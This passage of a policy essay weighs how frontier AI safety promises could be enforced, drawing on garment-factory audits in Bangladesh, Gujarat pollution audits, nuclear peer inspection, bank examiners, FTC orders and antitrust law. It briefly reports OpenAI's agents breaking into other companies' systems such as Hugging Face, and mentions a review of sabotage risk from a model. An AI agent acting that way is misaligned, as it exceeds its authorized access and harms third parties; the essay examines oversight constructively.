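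The Bangladeshi government's scheme did much worse. Of the 754 factories it was following up, only 21 had finished their repairs by early 2018. The government threatened to cancel the export licences of those that didn't finish by April, but few people believed it would give up the foreign exchange their exports earned. Many factories in the scheme were also poorer, so the lack of a credible penalty isn't the only explanation.

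Factories under the Accord made the easy repairs first. Of the factories with lockable gates, which can trap workers in a fire, 96 percent had removed them. But only 41 percent of those without adequate fire detection and alarms had installed and verified suitable systems. For boilers, the Accord checked only whether a wall separated them from workers. In July 2017, a boiler exploded at a factory the Accord covered, killing 13 people.

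Still, safety improved. Barrett and colleagues counted 17 accidents in Bangladeshi garment factories in 2013 that killed at least five people or injured at least ten. In each of the next four years, there were between two and five.

### The arbitration cases

The unions used their power over the clothing companies twice, bringing cases against two brands in 2016. The brands tried to have the cases thrown out, but the tribunal rejected their objections in September 2017 (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2017). One brand settled that December, according to *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* (2017) by IndustriALL, one of the two union federations that brought the cases.

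The unions accused the other brand of failing to require its suppliers to fix hazards in time. IndustriALL reports that the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and another $300,000 to a fund for supporting workers. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) records that both cases ended in July 2018.

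The $2 million was one of the largest payments a brand had made for safety in its supply chain, but it came to about $13,000 per factory, while the Accord put the average cost of repairing a factory at roughly $250,000. The settlement also kept the brand's name secret, which spared it much of the reputational damage. The cases mattered more as proof that the unions would sue and that a tribunal would hear their claims, which may have encouraged other brands to press their suppliers harder.

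*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits the Accord with dramatic improvements in building safety, despite substantial delays. It argues that the Accord worked largely because, unlike voluntary schemes, it imposed obligations on global companies. The comparison with the Alliance can't confirm that these legal obligations made the difference. There is firmer evidence that pressure from customers works. In a field experiment with 84 Bangladeshi suppliers, 29 clothing companies enforced a local law on workplace safety committees at a randomly chosen half of them. Those factories complied with the law more fully, and stronger committees improved measures of safety without lowering wages or employment.

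The response to Rana Plaza as a whole may have done more economic harm. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) estimated that Bangladesh had 33 percent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28 percent fewer jobs by 2017 than it would have had without the response. But the minimum wage also rose by 77 percent after the disaster, so it is hard to attribute the whole loss to safety enforcement. Some of the factories that closed were too dangerous to stay open.

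### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident brought tighter rules and public distrust for every American nuclear operator, not only the one responsible. Later that year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards throughout the industry. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, named for the operators' shared vulnerability, describes an extraordinary transformation in safety that the industry's self-regulation helped bring about.

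INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but presents them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums, which gives operators a financial reason to care about one another's performance as well as their own.

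INPO now also monitors plants between inspections. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how it collects data on equipment, power output and accidents or other events. Operators can compare the reactors at one site with each other, or a company's plants with the rest of the industry. If INPO sees a large enough gap, it formally identifies an area for improvement.

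It is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could with Responsible Care. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, also tightened its supervision after Three Mile Island.

### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. An NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985, and INPO reported further decline that December. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, reorganised its management in response to criticism from both bodies, but later admitted that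 this hadn't been enough.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of its operators' misconduct. INPO had identified the decline more than two years earlier. It had access to the facts and inspectors willing to report them, but it delivered its criticism privately to a company whose managers were part of the problem. The NRC could impose a much larger penalty, but it too had known about some of the misconduct long before it acted.

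After the shutdown, INPO's president, Zack Pate, called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", Three Mile Island Alert reports. INPO took its criticism to the company's board, and both the chairman and the president left in 1988. Pressure from other operators therefore had its clearest effect after the regulator's shutdown had made inaction expensive.

The table shows which of the four parts each scheme had.

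| Scheme | Access to the facts | Inspector without a stake | Penalty that hurts | Someone willing to impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Yes | No, the plant chose and paid the auditor | Closure or loss of utilities | Seldom on the basis of audits |
| Gujarat, new rules | Yes | Yes, with random assignment and repeat checks | The same | Mostly for extreme violations |
| Accord | Yes, with gaps such as boilers | Largely, since brands and unions shared control | Lost customers for factories, arbitration for brands | Yes, though slowly |
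| Alliance | Yes | Independent of factories, but not of brands | Lost customers for factories, little for brands | Yes, against factories |
| INPO alone | Yes | Partly, since the operators own it | Embarrassment and higher insurance costs | Too slowly at Peach Bottom |
| INPO with the NRC | Yes | Yes, the NRC is independent | Shutdown | Yes, but after a long delay |

### Why rivals have a harder problem

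In the 1980s, American electric utilities mostly served customers in their own regions, so a utility in Pennsylvania couldn't lose households to one in California by spending more on safety. State regulators also usually let utilities recover reasonable costs through their prices. When customers cover most of the cost of a precaution, it can be worth taking regardless of what other utilities do.

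Utilities could also let each other's engineers into their plants without giving away an advantage. If an engineer took home a better maintenance procedure, the plant that invented it would lose nothing. At an AI company, an inspector from a rival might learn how to train a better model. The rival would also gain customers if the inspection led to a delay, so it would have reason to exaggerate the faults it found. Alternatively, the companies might agree to inspect each other leniently.

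The contrast has weakened since the 1990s, when several states began opening electricity generation to competition. INPO survived this change, but a nuclear plant in a competitive market can usually sell whatever it generates at the going price, and it doesn't lose a technological lead by shutting down for repairs. Companies that design new reactors compete more directly, for the same customers and investors. TerraPower became the first of these companies to join INPO only in July 2026 (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). If its rivals also join and open their work to one another's engineers, these companies will be a closer precedent for AI.

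The clothing companies in the Accord were also direct rivals, but they enforced safety together. Their inspectors examined suppliers' buildings, not the companies' own designs or plans, and the suppliers paid for most of the repairs. AI developers would have to open their own work to inspection and bear the cost of any delay themselves. They would probably accept inspectors more readily if the inspectors didn't work for a rival, and take them more seriously if the penalty came from someone the developers depend on, such as a major customer.

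## Outside auditors and evaluators of frontier AI

On 29 September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that outside auditors would check their safety controls. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Outsiders could learn much more from either arrangement than from the earlier promises. It is less clear who would punish a company they caught breaking its word.

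### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers AI in general, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for the technology. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

The Accord sets up several layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and gives the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors then assess the company, and an independent board committee reviews progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could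 accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

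The Accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the six companies. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
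| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Finish its minimum internal standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is complying |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because companies must hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably check. The board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything, and Stan notes that the audits themselves have no deadline. Each company also sets its own standards, so it could choose easy ones and pass. Responsible Care's auditors had this problem when they certified chemical companies that had chosen modest goals.

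Still, deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has kept its first few promises. By February, outsiders should know whether all six companies have an auditor. But hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little, so full compliance would be weak evidence that the Accord had changed how anyone builds AI.

### Who chooses the auditor

Under the December timetable, each company hires its own auditor. Gujarat's polluting factories did the same until researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central pool, which cut false reports by about 80 percent. An AI auditor may be under even more pressure to please its clients, because the Accord has only six companies and losing one could cost a specialist firm much of its income.

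Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring it business, but the question is fair. Auditors can already be accredited to certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that standard mostly covers company procedures. An auditor can be good at checking procedures without being able to tell whether a model is dangerous.

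Financial auditing has had a similar crisis. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that concealed much of its debt. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the system depends on catching bad auditors.

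The six companies could copy Gujarat more directly by paying into a common fund, letting the White House task force draw each company's auditor by lot from an approved list, and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. The main difficulty is probably finding enough qualified people with no ties to any of the six, since drawing by lot would achieve little if the list held only a few firms that all hoped to work for OpenAI.

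### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors usually visit a laboratory, ask for documents and leave, while embedded evaluators stay and have access much like an employee's. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators in every frontier laboratory.

Continuing access matters because much happens before a model is released. An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch a training run might see whether managers overruled the safety staff, or what an unreleased model is doing inside the company, which someone who tests only the finished product can't see.

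Outside evaluation also shortens the time a defection can go unnoticed. In the repeated six-developer game, restraint is the better strategy when the chance of each further round is above 30 percent, provided rivals notice a defection after one round. Slower detection raises that threshold. If each round is one model release and developers release a model every three months, a yearly audit could take four rounds to expose a defector. The chance of each further round would then have to be above 74 percent, because 0.74^4 is about 0.3. An embedded evaluator who noticed the defection at once could bring the threshold back to 30 percent, but only if the evaluator could tell the rivals.

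The closest precedent is bank supervision. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, some of them permanently. The regulator chooses the examiners, and a bank can't replace one it finds too strict. Banks pay fees to one of the main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but they can't withhold the money after a bad report. The examiners' findings are confidential, which makes banks more willing to hand over sensitive information. The regulator can also order a bank to change its conduct.

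Examiners can become too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim found that examiners deferred too much to banks. One employee told him they had seen this deference set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Examiners can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that supervisors hadn't appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they found. Peach Bottom's inspectors also struggled to get problems fixed, although they were at least backed by a regulator that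 could close the plant.

An AI company that invites evaluators in can presumably also ask them to leave. Their independence therefore depends on the terms, above all on who can dismiss them and whether they may publish without the company's approval. Confidentiality is a harder problem in AI than in banking, where an examiner can keep a finding secret because the regulator will act on it. If an embedded evaluator has no regulator to report to, a confidential finding goes only to the company, and rivals don't get the assurance they would need before slowing down themselves. A short public statement of whether the company had kept to an agreed limit might be enough, and it wouldn't have to explain how the company trains its models.

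### What other outsiders can see

A company's terms can affect an outside evaluation. When METR, the nonprofit that keeps the list of safety frameworks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about the model's development. METR's conclusions depended partly on those answers, which it couldn't fully check. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR didn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free model access and computing credits.

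Later that year, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but published its objections to some of the reasoning. Reviews like this are useful because they show readers where the outsider and the company disagree, but both companies had given METR access voluntarily.

Government institutes can handle secrets that a company wouldn't give a nonprofit, but they also depend on companies' cooperation. The UK's institute received Google's Gemini 2.5 only after its release. According to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. The government may learn a great deal from classified tests about what a model can do, but the results can't reassure a rival that isn't allowed to see them.

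OpenAI's hacking incident in July shows why outsiders need access to more than the model they are testing. OpenAI's agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Duball, the *New York Times* obtained company emails and reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks.

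No test of the finished model would have revealed that. An investigator would need the emails to learn who had given the warnings, the logs to reconstruct what the agents did, and interviews to find out why nobody acted. The newspaper had the emails only because somebody shared them. An inquiry with a right to all three could also establish what leaks usually can't, such as whether similar incidents had gone unreported. But it would begin after the damage, whereas an embedded evaluator might have seen the warnings in time.

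### Who can punish a broken promise

Trump told reporters that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. But the FTC was already investigating, and in October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

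The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. This gives even a voluntary promise some legal force, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. A subpoena also gives the agency access to internal documents the company would never publish. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

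However, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek a penalty if the company violates the order.

In 2012, the FTC settled charges that Facebook (now Meta, a signatory of the Accord) had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement order required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which found its privacy controls effective between early 2015 and early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order. The new settlement created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and gave the FTC the power to approve and remove the assessor.

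The Accord's auditors and board committees resemble an arrangement that one of the companies already knows, but without the FTC's power over the choice of assessor. The fine also gives a rough idea of how much deterrence is possible. OpenAI's missed sales target in the autumn came to about $1 billion a month. If a delay cost that much, a $5 billion fine that was certain to be imposed would be enough to enforce a delay of up to five months, and a 50% chance of it would enforce about two and a half. But Facebook paid seven years after the original order, and an AI developer that thinks the race will be over by then has little to fear from such a fine.

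Private lawsuits have other limits. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). They sued under California's laws on unfair business practices, which generally require private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property. This is difficult when the main harm is a possible future catastrophe.

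The suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity and doesn't depend on a broken promise. If a warning becomes evidence against the person who gave it, executives have a reason to keep quiet about the next danger. A court could reduce this problem by considering what a company did about the risks it knew of, so that a company that gave a warning and took precautions would fare better than one that did neither.

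OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated a California law on computer fraud, and argue that the autonomy of OpenAI's agents doesn't excuse the company. A suit like this can make carelessness expensive once someone has been harmed, but it doesn't penalize a company that breaks its promises and happens to harm no one.

The government has sometimes acted faster than any court. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Nobody has tied this severe penalty to the promises in the Accord, so a company can't be sure that keeping those promises will protect it or that breaking them will bring the same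 treatment.

### Insurers, customers and staff

Insurers willing to cover AI risks could charge careful developers less, as they do careful nuclear operators. But in November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. A developer can't get a lower premium by reducing a risk that its policy excludes. Insurers also have little reason to price a catastrophe that would bankrupt them.

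Large customers may be good at enforcing a developer's promises about security but not its promises to delay a model. A bank that uses an AI model will care if the developer has lied about security, since the bank's own data could leak. It will mind much less if the developer breaks a promise to delay, because then it gets the better model sooner. The clothing companies in Bangladesh were different because an unsafe factory could embarrass them but did not make their shirts any better.

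Employees know the most and would be hard to replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Staff can evidently discipline a company quickly, but here they used that power against the board, which was supposed to oversee management. Many of them also had a financial stake in the company's success. The board committees in the Accord may face the same opposition if they decide to delay a profitable model.

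### Will companies just promise less?

A common objection to enforcement is that it will make promises vaguer. A lawyer who knows that the FTC may read a safety framework will want to replace "we will stop" with "we may consider stopping". Some developers have already hedged in this way without much enforcement. xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a system, and Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

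Suppose a precise promise earns a company 4 points of goodwill and a vague one earns 2. If nobody enforces promises, every company will make the precise one and break it whenever that is convenient. Now suppose enforcement is certain, and a company that is tempted to break the precise promise loses 3 points by keeping it. A company that expects a one-in-four chance of temptation values the precise promise at 4 − 0.75, or 3.25 points, and will still make it. A company that expects a nine-in-ten chance values it at only 1.3 points and will choose the vague one. Companies switch to the vague promise when the chance of temptation rises above two-thirds.

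So the objection is partly right, since enforcement does drive some companies to vaguer language. But those companies would probably have broken the precise promise anyway, so outsiders lose little and learn which companies were unwilling to be held to it. Outsiders learn this only if they notice the difference in wording, which makes comparisons such as the one by Stelling and colleagues useful. A comparison can't reveal which companies are unwilling if all six choose vague language together.

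Someone other than the company could also write the commitment. A company can refuse to sign a shared text, but it can't quietly weaken it. The Seoul commitments were a shared text, but each company set its own thresholds, and most of the vagueness was in those thresholds. The White House Accord similarly leaves minimum standards to the companies.

Another answer is to enforce promises that are easy to state precisely, such as "We will publish our test results within 30 days of release" or "Our evaluator may publish without our approval". Such promises leave little room for argument. They don't make a model safe by themselves, but they make it harder for a company to hide that it has broken a more important promise. A company that intends to keep its word loses little by making them.

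### What AI auditing has borrowed so far

The table compares the features that worked in Gujarat, Bangladesh and the American nuclear industry with what AI has at the start of December 2026.

| Feature | Where it worked | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with close access to the facts | Nuclear plants | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised it, and METR has had some |
| Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | Gujarat | No, each company hires its own |
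| A second team repeats some of the tests | Gujarat | Not part of the December timetable |
| A common standard | Bangladesh | No, companies set internal standards |
| Peers who see one another's results | Nuclear plants | Only in part, through published reports |
| Customers who together drop violators | Bangladesh | No comparable agreement |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Nuclear plants | The government has forced a withdrawal, but not over a broken promise |

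AI auditing has made the most progress on access, which companies can grant or withdraw on their own. It has made the least on how auditors are chosen, although that would be the cheapest problem to fix. The Gujarat reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, and even a thousand times that would be a trivial expense for any of the six companies. They have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and the timetable allows them to let someone else choose.

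## Antitrust law and rules that bind every developer

Outside evaluators could show each AI developer whether its rivals are holding back. But American developers that agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A law that requires all of them to take the same precautions removes this risk, because obeying a law isn't conspiring. The largest companies may try to shape such a law to keep new competitors out, though.

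### Why a joint pause is legally risky

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might fall into this stricter category. A pause, whatever its purpose, is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output as harshly as price-fixing.

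Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. A pause could also be much narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones. But developers can't be sure in advance that a court would treat them more leniently.

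The features that would make a pause work would also make it easier to challenge. Developers would need to commit to the pause, notify each other of dangerous results, check that everyone had stopped and punish those that hadn't. As Felstead points out, all of these help prove that an agreement exists and show what its terms are. A vague understanding would be safer in court, but it would give the developers little reason to trust each other.

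Companies also face private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. In September 2026, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit accusing them of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Public endorsements alone don't amount to an agreement, so the case may fail. But the companies were sued before they had announced any binding pact.

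Legal risk is most likely to deter developers when few of them have joined an agreement. In the six-developer example, three developers that restrain themselves jointly gain 1 point each, so an expected legal cost of 2 points each would deter them. Four developers would still gain 1 point each after that cost. If the expected cost were more than 7 points each, even an agreement among all six wouldn't be worth signing.

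### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models. All of these developers would then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once their models met agreed safety thresholds.

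The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk depends on what obliges a developer to pause. The table gives Felstead's view of each.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides to, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, because a court might condemn the agreement without hearing the reasons for it |
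| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests every developer's models | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges it to | Largely gone |

A shared auditor offers developers less protection from antitrust law than it seems to. Courts can treat separate contracts with a middleman as an agreement among competitors if each signed on the understanding that the others would. A conditional pledge works this way, so the condition that makes signing commercially safe could also expose developers to antitrust liability.

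OpenAI's charter might also raise an antitrust problem. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) argues that a promise only to stop competing with a more advanced project would be OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI also promised to assist that project on terms to be settled case by case, and the other company would presumably have to agree to those terms. The two companies might then have a contract that takes OpenAI out of the market.

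Other forms of cooperation, such as sharing research methods, reporting incidents to each other and testing each other's models, are much less risky. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have limited the tests because they feared regulators. They might equally have wanted to protect their secrets, and no change in antitrust law would remove that concern.

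### Guidance, an exemption or a legal duty

The easiest remedy is for the Department of Justice and the FTC to explain what they would allow. They published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. In 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still working on the update in July.

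Officials' statements since then have not been encouraging. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, but in August he cited almost weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). By that standard, a pause would look like a loss of competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he later questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The administration then dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as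 "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in mid-November, presents the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies how it views a particular plan. Such a letter could cover a specific pause, including its trigger and time limit. But neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop lawsuits by customers or by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

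Congress could reduce those risks. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits damages in some research collaborations to the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times those losses. It also ensures that courts apply the rule of reason. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to a specific danger. For sharing information, he suggests copying an existing exemption for companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators have tried to attach an AI exemption to a defence bill. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a proposed bill to protect companies that work together on AI security.

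Others doubt that developers need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' request implies. He is probably right about shared testing and incident reports, but a pause is harder to defend under existing law, and the companies sought the exemption to coordinate a slowdown.

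Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near future. It would also answer Ferguson's objection, because the decision about when to hold back would be made by someone who doesn't profit from it, rather than by the companies together, as an exemption would allow.

### How cigarette adverts left American television

American cigarette companies faced a similar legal obstacle in 1969. According to *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron, 1979), six companies had more than 99 percent of the market and competed mainly through advertising. Doron argues that adverts mostly persuaded smokers to change brands. If so, the companies were in a multipolar trap, because each had to spend heavily on advertising just to keep its share. His evidence includes a statement by a Philip Morris executive,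 who had an interest in denying that adverts created new smokers. The industry had already tried a voluntary advertising code, with fines of up to $100,000, but EBSCO reports that its limits were hard to interpret and enforce.

The companies had another reason to give up television. Since 1967, regulators had required broadcasters that carried cigarette adverts to give free time to anti-smoking messages. This time was worth about $50 million a year between 1968 and 1970, when cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6 percent a year. Broadcasters would no longer have to provide it if the cigarette adverts stopped.

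In July 1969, Philip Morris's chairman, Joseph Cullman, told the Senate that nine cigarette manufacturers were willing to end all television and radio advertising by 31 December if broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case. Time's *Tobacco* reports that they asked for protection from antitrust law because they feared broadcasters would accuse them of collusion and sue for triple damages. Broadcasters earned some $225 million a year from the adverts and vowed to fight any exemption.

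Congress banned the adverts instead, from 2 January 1971. Radio companies challenged the law in court, as MTSU's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* recounts, but it survived. The manufacturers no longer needed to agree among themselves to stop the adverts, and none of them could gain by returning to television while the others stayed off.

Historians of the ban disagree about how much money it saved the companies. Doron found that their advertising spending was $80 million lower in 1971 than in 1970 and remained well below its 1964–71 average for the next five years. But *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2013) found that spending fell sharply and then passed its old level within five years. Qi's figures probably deserve more weight because, according to an earlier draft of the study, they draw on confidential industry data that tobacco litigation made public.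 Qi attributes 26 percent of the later increase to companies' learning and the rest to ordinary competition. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) confirms that much of the money went into print advertising.

The evidence on profits is thinner. In 1968, the brokerage Smith, Barney forecast that ending television advertising would raise that year's earnings per share by about 25 percent at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60 percent at two smaller companies. This shows what investors expected, not whether profits rose. Total cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5 percent a year in the five years after the ban. Doron contrasts this with the earlier decline, but that decline was measured per person, so some of the difference reflects population growth. He also attributes some of the rise to milder cigarettes, which people smoked in larger numbers.

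Doron thought the ban would protect the six companies from newcomers, who would struggle to launch a brand without television. Later research partly supports this. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were significantly more likely to keep buying the same brand after the ban, and the 1999 study found that advertising had stimulated competition before it. But the 1986 study also found that smokers had become more sensitive to price, which helps newcomers with lower prices. The six companies already had nearly the whole market before the ban, so the ban can't have given it to them.

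The cigarette companies also got some protection from other rules. The U.S. Congress intended *Public Law 91-222* (1970) to spare them "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" regulations. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the Senate committee's bill barred states and local governments from regulating cigarettes and restricted what the FTC could do about print ads.

The ban got the companies out of the trap, because they all stopped advertising on television and did not return. It did much less for public health, partly because it also removed the anti-smoking messages that seem to have been reducing consumption. When AI companies ask for a common rule, lawmakers should therefore check which existing pressures it would remove, such as stricter state laws or the threat of lawsuits.

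### Published frameworks become legal duties

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. By August 2026, three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed laws on such frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their reasons for any important change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a company has less room to release a powerful model and declare that it isn't at the frontier. Developers must also publish a report on each new model no later than its release, so a delay like the one in Google's report on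 Gemini 2.5 Pro could now be illegal.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply, including by writing a framework and sending the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks. Developers can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must still comply with the Act by other means.

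The table compares the largest fines with the cost of a delay, again assuming that waiting costs a developer about $1 billion a month. The European figure assumes annual revenue of $50 billion.

| Law | Largest fine | Length of delay that would cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 45 minutes |
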